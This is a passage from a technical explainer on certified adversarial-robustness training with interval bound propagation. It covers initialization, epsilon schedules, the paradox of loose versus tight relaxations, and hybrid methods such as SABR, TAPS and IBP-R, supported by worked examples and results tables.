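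Xu and colleagues also wrote the library auto_LiRPA, which derives the bounds automatically for almost any architecture, much as existing software derives gradients. Researchers had previously worked out the linear rules by hand for each new type of network. The team used the library to train Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could replace up to six words in a sentence with synonyms. After standard training, the Transformer classified 82.0% of unaltered sentences correctly, but IBP could certify only 0.6%. IBP training raised certified accuracy to 76.6%, with 78.4% accuracy on unaltered sentences. Adding the backward pass raised certified accuracy to 77.4%.

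## Why does interval training need special initialization and slow schedules?

When Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks at radius 0.4 without raising epsilon gradually, none classified more than 11.35% of the test images correctly. The MNIST test set has 1,135 ones among its 10,000 images, so a network that always predicts "1" scores exactly 11.35%.

With the usual random initial weights, IBP's boxes get wider at every layer. By the last layer they can be so wide that the easiest way to reduce the interval loss is to give every input the same output.

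### Why wide boxes lead to a constant output

Take a network with two classes, and suppose IBP gives the margin on some training example a centre of 1 and a radius of 100. The lower bound on the margin is −99, so the interval loss is ln(1 + e⁹⁹), or about 99. Multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by a factor t changes the centre to t and the radius to 100t. The loss becomes

ln(1 + exp(99t)),

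which keeps falling as t falls, down to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at t = 0. At that point both classes get the same score for every input.

Shrinking the weights reduces the loss far more than learning to classify does. Doubling the centre from 1 to 2 reduces the loss by 1, while shrinking the last layer by 10% reduces it by almost 10. Shrinking also helps more for every other example whose radius is much larger than its centre, so at the start of training nearly all the examples push the weights towards zero.

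Switching off ReLUs also narrows the boxes, because a ReLU that is off throughout the box adds no width to the next layer. But such a ReLU carries no information about the input, and no gradient flows back through it to switch it on again.

### How fast the boxes grow

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated how much interval radii grow at each layer. Suppose each neuron has n inputs, and the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The affine rule multiplies radii by |W|, so each neuron's radius is the sum of its n input radii, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. The average of |weight| is s√(2/π), so an affine layer multiplies the average radius by n · s√(2/π).

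The ReLU then halves the average radius. Because the weights are as likely to be positive as negative, each interval is as likely as its mirror image. The interval [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3] after the ReLU, with width 3, and its mirror image [−3, 1] becomes [0, 1], with width 1. Their average width is 2, half the original 4. The same happens for every such pair, including stable ones: [1, 5] keeps its width of 4 and [−5, −1] shrinks to 0. Together, the two steps give

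growth per layer = (n/2) · s√(2/π) = ns/√(2π).

Kaiming initialization, a standard choice for ReLU networks, sets the standard deviation s of the weights to √(2/n), where n is the layer width. This keeps ordinary signals at about the same size from layer to layer, but the boxes grow by a factor of √(n/π) per layer. At a width of 500 the factor is 12.6, so five layers widen the boxes about 320,000 times.

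To keep the average width constant, Shi and colleagues set the growth to 1 and solve for s:

s = √(2π)/n.

At a width of 500, this reduces the standard deviation from 0.063 to 0.005. The table compares this choice, which the team calls IBP initialization, with earlier methods. The last two columns give growth factors they measured on a seven-layer convolutional network. For a convolution, n is the number of values in each neuron's input window, so a 3-by-3 window over 64 channels has n = 576.

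| Initialization | Growth per layer | n = 576 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier (uniform) | √n/4 | 6.0 | 45.3 |
| Orthogonal | no simple formula | 9.6 | 72.2 |
| Kaiming (Gaussian) | √(n/π) | 13.5 | 102.1 |
| IBP initialization | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Smaller weights make the boxes narrower but leave their tightness, tau, unchanged. They also shrink ordinary signals. In a layer of width n with weights of typical size s, signals scale with s√n because positive and negative terms partly cancel, while box widths scale with sn, so no value of s keeps both stable in a wide network. At a width of 500, IBP initialization keeps the boxes stable but makes the differences between images about 12.6 times smaller at each layer.

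### Starting with a small epsilon

If epsilon is small enough, the boxes are narrow even with ordinary initial weights. In the example with a centre of 1 and a radius of 100, dividing epsilon by 1,000 reduces the radius to about 0.1. The lower bound on the margin is then about 0.9, and shrinking the last layer would increase the loss. The network can first learn to classify, then adapt its weights as epsilon grows and the boxes widen.

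Gowal and colleagues start with a warm-up on the ordinary loss alone. Then, during the ramp-up, they raise epsilon and lower kappa together, linearly. On MNIST, the warm-up takes 2,000 of the 60,000 training steps and the ramp-up takes 10,000. On CIFAR-10, the warm-up takes 5,000 of the 100,000 steps and the ramp-up takes 50,000, so more than half of training takes place below the target radius.

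The evidence for changing kappa gradually is weaker than the evidence for changing epsilon gradually. The paper reports that lowering kappa slowly gives better natural accuracy, but its ablation study, which removes parts of the method one at a time, does not include kappa.

They also often trained at a larger epsilon than the one they tested. Their best MNIST network at a test epsilon of 0.1 was trained at 0.2, and on CIFAR-10 and SVHN they trained at an epsilon 10% above the target. They found this helps robustness carry over to new images.

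### Penalizing wide boxes directly

The interval loss depends only on the box at the end of the network. Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, added every layer's squared box widths to the loss, which directly penalizes wide boxes in the early layers.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their verified error after 100 epochs was more than 20 percentage points lower than with plain IBP training on the same schedule. In a run at 4/255, plain IBP training reduced the ordinary test error to about 20%, but the verified error stayed at 100% for over 100 epochs. The new loss reduced the verified error steadily. On MNIST at radius 0.4, plain IBP training failed when epsilon was raised 2.5 times faster than in Gowal and colleagues' schedule, but training with the penalty still worked.

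The team also tracked the hidden boxes, which shrank without any explicit penalty when plain IBP training succeeded and did not stabilize when it failed. Final errors were similar with and without the penalty, so its main benefit was faster and more reliable training.

### Batch normalization and shorter schedules

A network can satisfy a penalty on box width by making all its signals smaller. Shi and colleagues prevented this by adding batch normalization after every convolution and every hidden fully connected layer. Batch normalization rescales ordinary signals to a standard size, so shrinking the weights no longer makes the boxes narrower relative to the signals. It also centres the signals around zero, which makes it harder for training to switch most ReLUs off. Earlier certified networks had used it in only some layers or not at all.

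The team added two penalties, which it applied only while epsilon was rising:

- The width penalty applies when a layer's average box width is more than twice that of the input box.
- The balance penalty compares ReLUs that are on throughout the box with those that are off throughout it. It applies when one group contributes more than twice as much as the other to the mean or variance of the layer's interval centres.

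Both penalties fade to zero as epsilon approaches its target. The components were tested on a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, trained for 160 epochs. The table shows verified errors averaged over five runs.

| Batch normalization | IBP initialization | Penalties | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | None | 69.43% |
| Convolutions only | No | None | 69.21% |
| All layers | No | None | 67.01% |
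| All layers | Yes | None | 67.63% |
| All layers | Yes | Width | 66.74% |
| All layers | Yes | Balance | 66.46% |
| All layers | No | Both | 66.34% |
| All layers | Yes | Both | 65.58% |

Batch normalization in all layers gave the largest improvement. IBP initialization did not help on its own, even though it is the most direct remedy for growing boxes. Shi and colleagues suggest this is because epsilon is tiny at the start anyway and because smaller ordinary signals can slow early learning. The initialization did help when combined with both penalties, and it mattered more for a deeper network on Tiny ImageNet. Replacing Xavier with Kaiming initialization, which makes the starting boxes even wider, raised the verified error of plain IBP training from 67.01% to 68.07%.

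As the team expected, batch normalization lowered the share of ReLUs that were off throughout the box from 91% to 76% and raised the share that were on throughout it from 7% to 21%.

The best run with the full method had a verified error of 65.03%. Gowal and colleagues had reached 68.44% with interval bounds after 3,200 epochs, and Xu and colleagues had reached 66.62% after 2,000. Shi and colleagues estimate that their training took about a twentieth of the total computing time that Xu and colleagues used. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, Shi and colleagues reduced the best published verified error from 84.14% to 82.36% and the training time from 800 epochs to 80.

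Much of this gain came from batch normalization alone. With batch normalization in all layers, plain IBP training beat the result of Gowal and colleagues on CIFAR-10 in 160 epochs, and it reached 82.84% on Tiny ImageNet. Batch normalization also helped CROWN-IBP, but the new initialization and penalties made no significant difference. This fits the team's diagnosis, because CROWN-IBP has tighter bounds early in training and does not favour inactive ReLUs as strongly.

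### When is training guaranteed to converge?

Interval training provably works at a fixed epsilon in a simple case. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved this in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* for a two-class network with one hidden layer of h ReLUs and a single output, whose sign gives the predicted label. The hidden weights start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The output weights are 1/√h or −1/√h at random and stay fixed. Training follows the gradient of the interval loss in infinitesimally small steps.

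The inputs must lie between epsilon and 1 in every coordinate and must not be too close to zero. Also, no input in one example's perturbation box may be a multiple of an input in another's. The network has no bias terms, so doubling an input doubles the output and can't change its sign. If the boxes of two examples with different labels contained inputs that were multiples of each other, no such network could classify every input in both boxes correctly.

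Under these assumptions, a small enough epsilon and a large enough h guarantee that training reaches a point where IBP certifies every training example, with probability at least 1 − p for any chosen p. For N training examples with d coordinates each, the proof's main condition is

(C₁p²g² − C₂ · epsilon · d^2.5 · N⁴) · √h > d^1.5 · N⁴,

where C₁ and C₂ are positive and do not depend on h or epsilon. (The printed theorem differs slightly from this condition and appears to contain misprints.) The number g measures how independently training can adjust the bounds of different examples. It is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares the gradients of these bounds at initialization, and the assumption about multiples makes it positive.

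When epsilon is zero, the condition holds for any sufficiently wide network. As epsilon grows, so does the required width, until the expression in brackets is no longer positive and no width is enough. This is again because box widths add up while ordinary signals cancel. With output weights of size 1/√h, the typical output at initialization stays about the same as the network gets wider, but its interval radius grows as √h. A wider network is therefore more flexible but starts with a higher interval loss.

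The proof also needs a second limit on epsilon, which ensures that few ReLUs change state during training. In a wide network each neuron's weights move only slightly, so the gradients stay close to their initial values and the loss falls exponentially.

These conditions are far from those used in practice. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on the MNIST digits 2 and 5, d^2.5 · N⁴ is around 10²³, so the theorem covers only radii much smaller than any in common use. It also does not cover deeper networks or gradual increases in epsilon, and it gives no guarantee for new images.

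The experiment shows that extra width may not be enough for training to succeed, although exceeding the theorem's limit does not prove that training will fail. With epsilon fixed at 0.04, the training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons. At larger radii, it was close to 50%, the error expected from guessing between two digits.

### Which shortcuts cost accuracy

After 2021, researchers often simplified the original schedule by dropping the gradual change in kappa and using at most one epoch of warm-up. Shi and colleagues had also trained on CIFAR-10 at the test radius, because training at a 10% larger radius made little difference in their experiments.

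Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, revisited these choices with an automated search over the initial and final values of kappa, the lengths of the warm-up and ramp-up, the training epsilon and many other settings. They tried 300 configurations per training method on each benchmark, looking for the best trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy.

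For plain IBP training, the best trade-offs came from putting more weight on the ordinary loss than was customary. Kappa was among the most influential settings on every benchmark, and high values often worked well with longer warm-ups and ramp-ups. For CROWN-IBP, the team concluded that changing kappa gradually is crucial and that researchers should not have abandoned the practice.

Training with a larger epsilon than the test epsilon raised IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on Tiny ImageNet. For CROWN-IBP on Tiny ImageNet, the usual weight on the two penalties from Shi and colleagues was too high, and lowering it gave strictly better trade-offs.

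The table compares selected IBP networks from this search with those from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that tuned its settings by grid search. Each cell gives natural accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Dataset | Epsilon | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |

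Better settings raised natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two percentage points at the same certified accuracy, and improved both kinds of accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. The search changed many settings at once, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from kappa or any other single setting.

There is probably no single best schedule. For one newer method that combines interval bounds with adversarial attacks, longer ramp-ups helped on CIFAR-10 but shorter ones helped on Tiny ImageNet.

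Kaulen and colleagues also warn that these accuracies are too optimistic because they chose the settings using the test images, as earlier researchers commonly had. When they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a separate validation set, the trade-offs on the test images were worse in almost every case.

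## Why do loose intervals train better networks than tighter bounds?

Tighter bounds certify more images than intervals do on a network trained only for accuracy. At large perturbation radii, however, training on tighter bounds usually gives lower certified accuracy than training on intervals. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues compared five relaxations on a small convolutional network for MNIST in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021).

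| Relaxation | Average share certified, ordinary network | Certified accuracy after training with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 10% | 86.8% |
| Symbolic intervals | 25% | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 31% | 75.4% |
| Zonotopes | 43% | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 48% | 70.2% |

The middle column shows averages over radii from 0 to 0.07 on a single network trained only for accuracy. For the last column, the team trained a new network with each relaxation and certified it with the same relaxation at radius 0.3. In this comparison, CROWN-IBP always keeps beta at 1, so it never switches to the plain interval loss.

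The paradox persists when every network is certified with the same complete verifier instead of the relaxation it was trained with, as in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024). On a three-layer MNIST network at radius 0.3, certified accuracy was 77.23% after interval training and 66.69% after training with DeepPoly, whose bounds are mathematically identical to CROWN's.

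The three main explanations are that tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimize, that networks adapt to intervals during training, and that intervals restrict the weights in a way that helps certification.

### Tighter bounds can be harder to optimize

With a perfect optimizer, a strictly tighter relaxation would never do worse than IBP. Jovanović and colleagues prove this by considering the weights that give the highest certified accuracy with IBP. A strictly tighter relaxation certifies at least as many images with those weights, so its own best result is at least as high.

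Symbolic intervals are strictly tighter than plain ones, and they also certify 86.8% of images on the interval-trained network in the table. Training with symbolic intervals reached only 83.7%, so it missed weights that would have given a better result. This argument does not apply to CROWN, which can be looser than IBP.

The team blames two properties of the training loss. A relaxation is continuous if its bounds never jump when the weights change slightly. For an example of a jump, take a network that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and an adjustable constant w. For w between −1 and 1, the ReLU is unstable and the true minimum is 1, which IBP finds exactly. CROWN's usual adaptive strategy chooses its lower line by comparing the two ends of the ReLU's input interval:

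- If w ≤ 0, it uses the horizontal line at 0, and the lower bound is 1.
- If w > 0, it uses the line x + w, and the lower bound is w.

The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past zero. Suppose we train the network to raise this bound, starting from w = 0.05. The slope there is 1, so gradient descent increases w, and the bound returns to 1 only when w reaches 1. Reducing w by 0.05 would also have returned the bound to 1, but the gradient does not reflect the jump.

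Symbolic interval bounds jump when a ReLU becomes stable. Take ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w) with x in [−1, 1]. The difference is always 0, but while the ReLU is unstable the method discards its formula and returns a lower bound of −(1 + w). This bound falls towards −2 as w rises to 1, then jumps to 0 at w = 1, where the ReLU becomes stable and the formulas cancel. The plain interval bound also falls to −2 but stays there, so it is looser but continuous. Zonotope bounds are also continuous, because their bounding lines tilt gradually towards the stable case.

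The second property, sensitivity, measures how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. If the first layer's weights move a distance d in the direction of the gradient, each bound can be written as a ratio of two polynomials in d. The sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can reach. For plain and symbolic intervals it is 1. Sloping lines raise it because the slope of the upper line, u/(u − l), is a ratio of quantities that depend on d, and adding many such fractions with different denominators produces a fraction of much higher degree.

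For zonotopes and CROWN on a network with k hidden layers of M neurons, the team derives a limit of

2 · 3^(k−1) · M^k.

With four hidden layers of 400 neurons, this is more than a trillion. It is a worst-case limit, and the actual bounds may be much simpler. But functions of high degree can have many local optima, where gradient descent gets stuck.

The next table compares these properties with certified accuracy. The MNIST results are for a fully connected network at radius 0.3, and the others are for convolutional networks at 8/255.

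| Relaxation | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | Yes | 74.0% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| Symbolic intervals | No | Yes | 57.0% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| Zonotopes | Yes | No | 64.2% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| CROWN-IBP | No | No | 70.5% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| CROWN | No | No | 57.3% | 23.4% | Out of memory |

Only intervals have both favourable properties, and they come first in every column. Their lead on MNIST is less certain than it looks, because 74.0% was the best of ten interval runs with different random seeds. The ten runs averaged 70.7%, about the same as the single CROWN-IBP run.

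The two properties do not explain how the other methods rank. CROWN-IBP lacks both but comes second everywhere, ahead of methods that lack only one. Jovanović and colleagues point out that CROWN-IBP has fewer jumps than CROWN and a lower degree limit than zonotopes. These differences don't explain why it beats symbolic intervals, whose sensitivity is as low as IBP's.

The team tested the effect of jumps more directly by varying their number and keeping the rest of the method the same. They loosened IBP by widening every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU. They also made discontinuous versions, in which the extra width jumps between zero and that amount. These are strictly tighter than the continuous version. With an added width of 1, certified accuracy on MNIST was 80.0% for the continuous version, 81.8% for a version with few jumps, and 57.0% for one with a thousand times as many.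 The harm from many jumps therefore outweighed the benefit of tighter bounds, though a few jumps did no harm. With an added width of only 0.01, the number of jumps had little effect.

Removing the jumps from existing relaxations proved difficult because repairing one property usually damaged another. None of the many variants of symbolic intervals, zonotopes and CROWN tested trained better networks than IBP.

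In 2021, Lee and colleagues proposed a related explanation, that training succeeds when the loss is smooth, meaning that it varies little along the path the optimizer takes. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory assumes a limit on how steeply the loss can change, which a loss with jumps violates. The theory therefore can't explain the poor results of symbolic intervals, CROWN or CROWN-IBP. Smoothness and continuity remain the standard explanation, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* repeated it in 2026.

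### Networks adapt to intervals during training

Intervals are very loose on random weights, but training can make them almost exact.

Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for linear networks. Let R(epsilon) be the average interval loss at radius epsilon, so that R(epsilon) − R(0) is the extra loss due to the boxes. Under the theorem's assumptions,

∇(R(epsilon) − R(0)) · ∇tau ≤ 0,

where both gradients are with respect to the weights. To first order, a small gradient descent step on the extra loss therefore never reduces tightness.

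The assumptions are strong. Every input coordinate must lie between −1 and 1, and tau must be the same positive number for every pair of an input and an output. A small change to the weights must also affect the IBP radii much more, in relative terms, than the optimal radii. Let W* be the matrix |W_L ⋯ W₁|, which gives the optimal radii, and W† the matrix |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|, which gives the IBP radii. For every entry, the theorem requires

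‖∇W*‖ / W* ≤ c · ‖∇W†‖ / W†,

and it is enough for c to be at most 1/(1 + 4M), where M is the largest row sum of W*. If M is 1, c can be 0.2. (The printed theorem has a different denominator on the right, but the proof uses this one.)

The linear version of the worked example violates the equal-tau assumption, because the ratio of optimal to IBP radius is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The ReLU version still behaves as the theorem predicts. If x₂ has an adjustable weight w between 0 and 1, and epsilon is 1, the margin's true radius is 1 and its IBP radius is 1 + w, so tau is 1/(1 + w). The earlier training step lowered w from 1 to about 0.85, which raised tau from 0.5 to 0.54.

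Experiments on real ReLU networks show the same effect. Mao and colleagues measured tau on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. They took the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R from earlier publications.

| Training method | Tau | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
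| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

COLT combines adversarial training with a tighter relaxation and uses no intervals. IBP-R uses interval bounds as a mild penalty, and SABR propagates a smaller box than the full perturbation box. Interval training made the bounds about 800 times tighter, relative to the optimal box, than adversarial training did. But it also gave the lowest certified accuracy in the table, so a stronger verifier can certify a network even if its interval bounds are loose.

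At 8/255, tight intervals were more useful. IBP had a tau of 0.977 and a certified accuracy of 31.0%, and SABR had a tau of 0.950 and a certified accuracy of 31.2%. COLT and IBP-R had much lower taus, 0.057 and 0.124, and certified only 26.7% and 27.9%.

Networks also adapt to relaxations other than intervals. Jovanović and colleagues certified their MNIST networks with methods not used to train them. On the interval-trained convolutional network at radius 0.3, zonotopes and CROWN each certified less than half of the test images, compared with 86.8% for IBP. On the CROWN-trained network, IBP certified none. Adaptation therefore explains how interval training can succeed despite very loose initial bounds, but not why it does better than training with other relaxations, since networks adapt to those too.

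### Width helps more than depth

At initialization, tightness falls exponentially with depth but only as the square root of width, so training must restrict the weights more strongly in a deep network to tighten the boxes. Mao and colleagues tested this by training convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They measured IBP-certified accuracy on the training images to see how well each network could fit the data under interval training.

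Training accuracy peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though a deeper network should be able to fit the training data better. Tau after training fell up to seven layers and then rose. The team interprets the rise as a sign of stronger restrictions on the weights. Widening a seven-layer network to as much as 16 times the standard width steadily improved training accuracy, with diminishing returns, while tau gradually fell.

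Width also helped on test images. On a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers, widening each layer from 100 to 400 neurons raised certified accuracy at radius 0.1 from 67.71% to 79.89%, while tau fell from 0.871 to 0.803. Gains were small on the larger convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, doubling the width raised SABR's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 62.84% to 63.28% but lowered IBP's at 8/255 from 34.17% to 33.98%.

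### Intervals restrict the network, at a price

Interval training is a strong form of regularization. It limits how freely a network can fit its training data, because exact bounds require all paths from an input to an output to have the same sign. In the CIFAR-10 comparison at 2/255, natural accuracy was 81.2% after adversarial training and 63.0% after interval training.

Inactive ReLUs may add to this loss. Lyu and colleagues suspect that switching off most ReLUs limits what a network can represent. They designed ParamRamp, an activation function with adjustable parameters, to keep a greater variety of neurons in use.

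The restriction is stronger than necessary at small radii. SABR makes this easy to test because it propagates a box whose radius is lambda times the perturbation radius, and lambda = 1 is IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues found that reducing lambda from 1 to about 0.4 improved both natural and certified accuracy. Tau depended mainly on the size of the propagated box, so a smaller box restricted the weights less, even at the same epsilon.

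The restriction may be useful at large radii. Balauca and colleagues speculate that large perturbations leave many more ReLUs unstable, which makes verification much harder, and that CROWN does not restrict the network enough to prevent this. When Zhang and colleagues developed CROWN-IBP, they had suspected instead that CROWN restricts the network too much.

With ordinary gradient training at radius 0.3, Balauca and colleagues' three-layer MNIST network reached a natural accuracy of 91.02% with IBP and 85.70% with the tighter CROWN bounds. If regularization alone explained the paradox, IBP should have given the lower accuracy. When they trained on a smoothed loss instead, IBP reached 89.16% and CROWN 91.05%. This suggests that poor optimization had hidden the benefit of CROWN's weaker restrictions.

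### When tighter bounds win

The paradox appears mostly at large radii. On the fully connected MNIST network of Jovanović and colleagues, certified accuracy at radius 0.1 was 89.5% with intervals, 91.6% with CROWN and 92.5% with zonotopes.

Balauca and colleagues tried to extend the advantage of tighter bounds by removing jumps and narrow local minima from the loss. Their method, Gaussian loss smoothing, replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over random changes to those weights:

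smoothed loss(weights) = average of loss(weights + noise).

The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation sigma. The smoothed loss is provably differentiable everywhere, provided the original loss does not grow too fast. If sigma is too small, the bad minima remain, but if it is too large, the loss becomes almost flat and useful minima disappear too.

In the one-neuron example, CROWN's lower bound jumps from 1 to 0 as w rises past zero. At w = 0.05 its slope is 1, so training increases w, away from the better values. With sigma at 0.1, the smoothed bound has a slope of about −2.8 at the same point, so training reduces w and crosses the jump.

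The average is too hard to compute exactly, so the team estimated it in two ways. The first, PGPE, compares the loss when random noise is added to the weights with the loss when the same noise is subtracted from them. It repeats this for 128 pairs and moves the weights in the directions that reduced the loss. PGPE needs no gradients, so it also works with relaxations that don't provide them. The table gives certified accuracy for a three-layer network.

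| Dataset | Epsilon | IBP, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, CROWN beat IBP in all four settings, but it beat ordinary interval training only at the two smaller radii. PGPE made IBP worse in every setting, probably because 128 random directions cover only a small part of a space with thousands of weights.

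Another difference is that PGPE training began from an adversarially trained network, while ordinary training began from random weights. In a separate MNIST test, the starting network already had a certified accuracy of 94.02%, and PGPE with CROWN raised it only to 94.19%. Some of CROWN's success in the table may therefore come from its starting point.

The second method, randomized gradient smoothing (RGS), takes the ordinary gradient at two randomly changed sets of weights and averages them. This only doubles the cost of CROWN training, so the team could use it on five-layer networks. These are the results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

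| Training method | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.92% | 45.36% |
| CROWN | 65.43% | 53.16% |
| CROWN with RGS | 67.88% | 54.91% |

CROWN beat IBP by almost eight percentage points without any smoothing, and RGS added less than two. With RGS, CROWN beat 53.81%, the best result from the interval-based methods that the team tuned for this network. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, certified accuracy was 13.92% with IBP and 19.73% with CROWN and RGS together.

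It is unclear why RGS helps. Averaging gradients does not account for a jump in the loss, because the jump does not affect the gradients on either side. In the one-neuron example at w = 0.05, the average slope is about 0.7, which still moves w in the wrong direction. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS does not in general follow the smoothed loss when the original loss has jumps, and that factors other than continuity, smoothness and sensitivity may contribute to the paradox.

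Intervals still gave better results at large radii. On the five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, certified accuracy was 29.12% with IBP and 25.25% with CROWN and RGS. Starting the CROWN training from the finished IBP network improved on IBP by only 0.13 points, to 29.25%. The same approach helped more on MNIST at radius 0.3, raising certified accuracy from 87.71% to 88.69%.

Training with CROWN and RGS also takes far more computation. Interval training of the five-layer CIFAR-10 network took one hour on a single graphics processor. CROWN with RGS took 2.2 processor-hours per epoch, or about 350 for all 160 epochs, and PGPE would need an estimated 48 per epoch. Even RGS required too much computation for the seven-layer network that the leading interval-based methods use. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN with RGS reached a best certified accuracy of 59.34% on a wider five-layer network, compared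 with 63.24% for an interval-based method on the seven-layer one.

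## How are intervals used in certified training today, and how good are the results?

The leading methods now use intervals for only part of the training loss and adversarial attacks for the rest. The combined loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. To prove robustness, an exact verifier checks the network after training.

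### Why training can do without a sound bound

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) trained the same seven-layer convolutional network, CNN7, with a range of methods. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 2/255, adversarial training gave a natural accuracy of 88.67%, and the network withstood strong attacks on 72.41% of the test images. But the verifier, with 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove the network robust on any of the first ten images. Interval training gave a certified accuracy of 55.99% and a natural accuracy of 67.49%. The newer methods aim for a network between these two.

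The true worst-case loss is at least the adversarial loss, because an attack evaluates the network at one allowed input, and at most the interval loss. In the worked example with epsilon at 1, an attack that reaches x₁ = 1 gives the true worst-case loss of 0.31, while the interval loss is 1.31.

Training on attacks alone does not push a network to become easier to verify. Suppose x₂ again has an adjustable weight w. At x₁ = 1 the margin is 1 for every w, so the adversarial loss has zero slope in w and training leaves the loose interval bounds unchanged. The interval loss has a slope of about 1.46 at w = 1. Even a mixed loss that includes the interval loss with a coefficient of only 0.01 has a slope of about 0.0146, so training slowly reduces w.

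An unsound training loss can't cause a false certificate, because the final verifier checks only the finished weights. At worst, the verifier fails to certify the network. But an unsound loss makes the final check much more important. For one published network at 2/255, trained with the MTL-IBP method described below, Kaulen and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 51.35% with incomplete verification and 63.24% with a slower, exact verifier, a difference of almost 12 points.

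### IBP-R: a penalty on unstable neurons

IBP-R, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds an interval penalty to adversarial training. For each training image, it takes three steps:

1. Run an attack and compute the loss at the input it finds.
2. Pass the full perturbation box through the network with IBP to get bounds l and u on the input of every ReLU.
3. Add up u · |l| over the unstable ReLUs, multiply the sum by a small weight, and add it to the loss.

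(The formula printed in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* makes this penalty negative, but it presumably means the magnitude.)

The product u · |l| is twice the area of the triangle between the ReLU's graph and CROWN's upper line, so reducing it helps verifiers that use linear bounds. In the worked example, both ReLUs have inputs in [−2, 2], so the penalty is 4 + 4 = 8 before weighting. With the adjustable weight w, the penalty is 2(1 + w)², which falls to 2 at w = 0.

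### SABR: a small box around an attack point

SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, keeps the interval loss but computes it on a smaller box:

1. Run an attack inside the full perturbation box.
2. Choose a box of radius lambda · epsilon around the attack point. If it would stick out of the full box, move its centre inwards until it fits.
3. Pass the small box through the network with IBP and compute the interval loss from the result.

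Suppose the attack in the worked example finds (1, 0), and lambda is 0.5. The centre moves to (0.5, 0), so x₁ lies in [0, 1] and x₂ in [−0.5, 0.5]. Both hidden neurons are then at most 1.5, and the lower bound on the margin is 0. For a general lambda the bound is 1 − 2 lambda, which equals the true minimum of 1 at lambda = 0 and IBP's bound of −1 at lambda = 1.

The loss can also be too low. If the attack starts at (−0.8, 0.1), both ReLUs are off and the slope is zero, so the attack stays there. With lambda at 0.1, both ReLUs are off throughout the small box, and SABR computes a lower bound of 3. This gives a loss of 0.05, but the true worst-case loss is 0.31.

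On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR weakens the interval term further by shrinking the bounds at every ReLU by a constant factor.

### TAPS: intervals first, attacks afterwards

TAPS divides the network instead of the input box. It works as follows:

1. Split the network into an earlier and a later part.
2. Pass the perturbation box through the earlier part with IBP, which gives a box of hidden values.
3. For each rival class, attack the later part by searching this hidden box for values that give the lowest margin.
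4. Compute the loss from these margins and use it to adjust the weights of both parts.

IBP makes the hidden box too large, but the attack may miss the box's worst point, so the two errors partly cancel. They don't cancel in the worked example, because the box around z₁ and z₂ already contains the impossible corner (2, 2), and an attack that finds this corner returns −1, the same bound as IBP. TAPS can help only if intervals would lose much precision in the later part of the network.

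A variant called STAPS combines the two ideas by starting TAPS from SABR's small box.

### CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP: mixing the two ends directly

In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), De Palma and colleagues showed that much simpler formulas have the same effect as SABR. They call a loss expressive if raising a single parameter, alpha, from 0 to 1 increases it continuously from the adversarial loss to the interval loss. They prove that SABR and three new losses are expressive.

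All three run an attack and an ordinary IBP pass over the full box, then combine the results:

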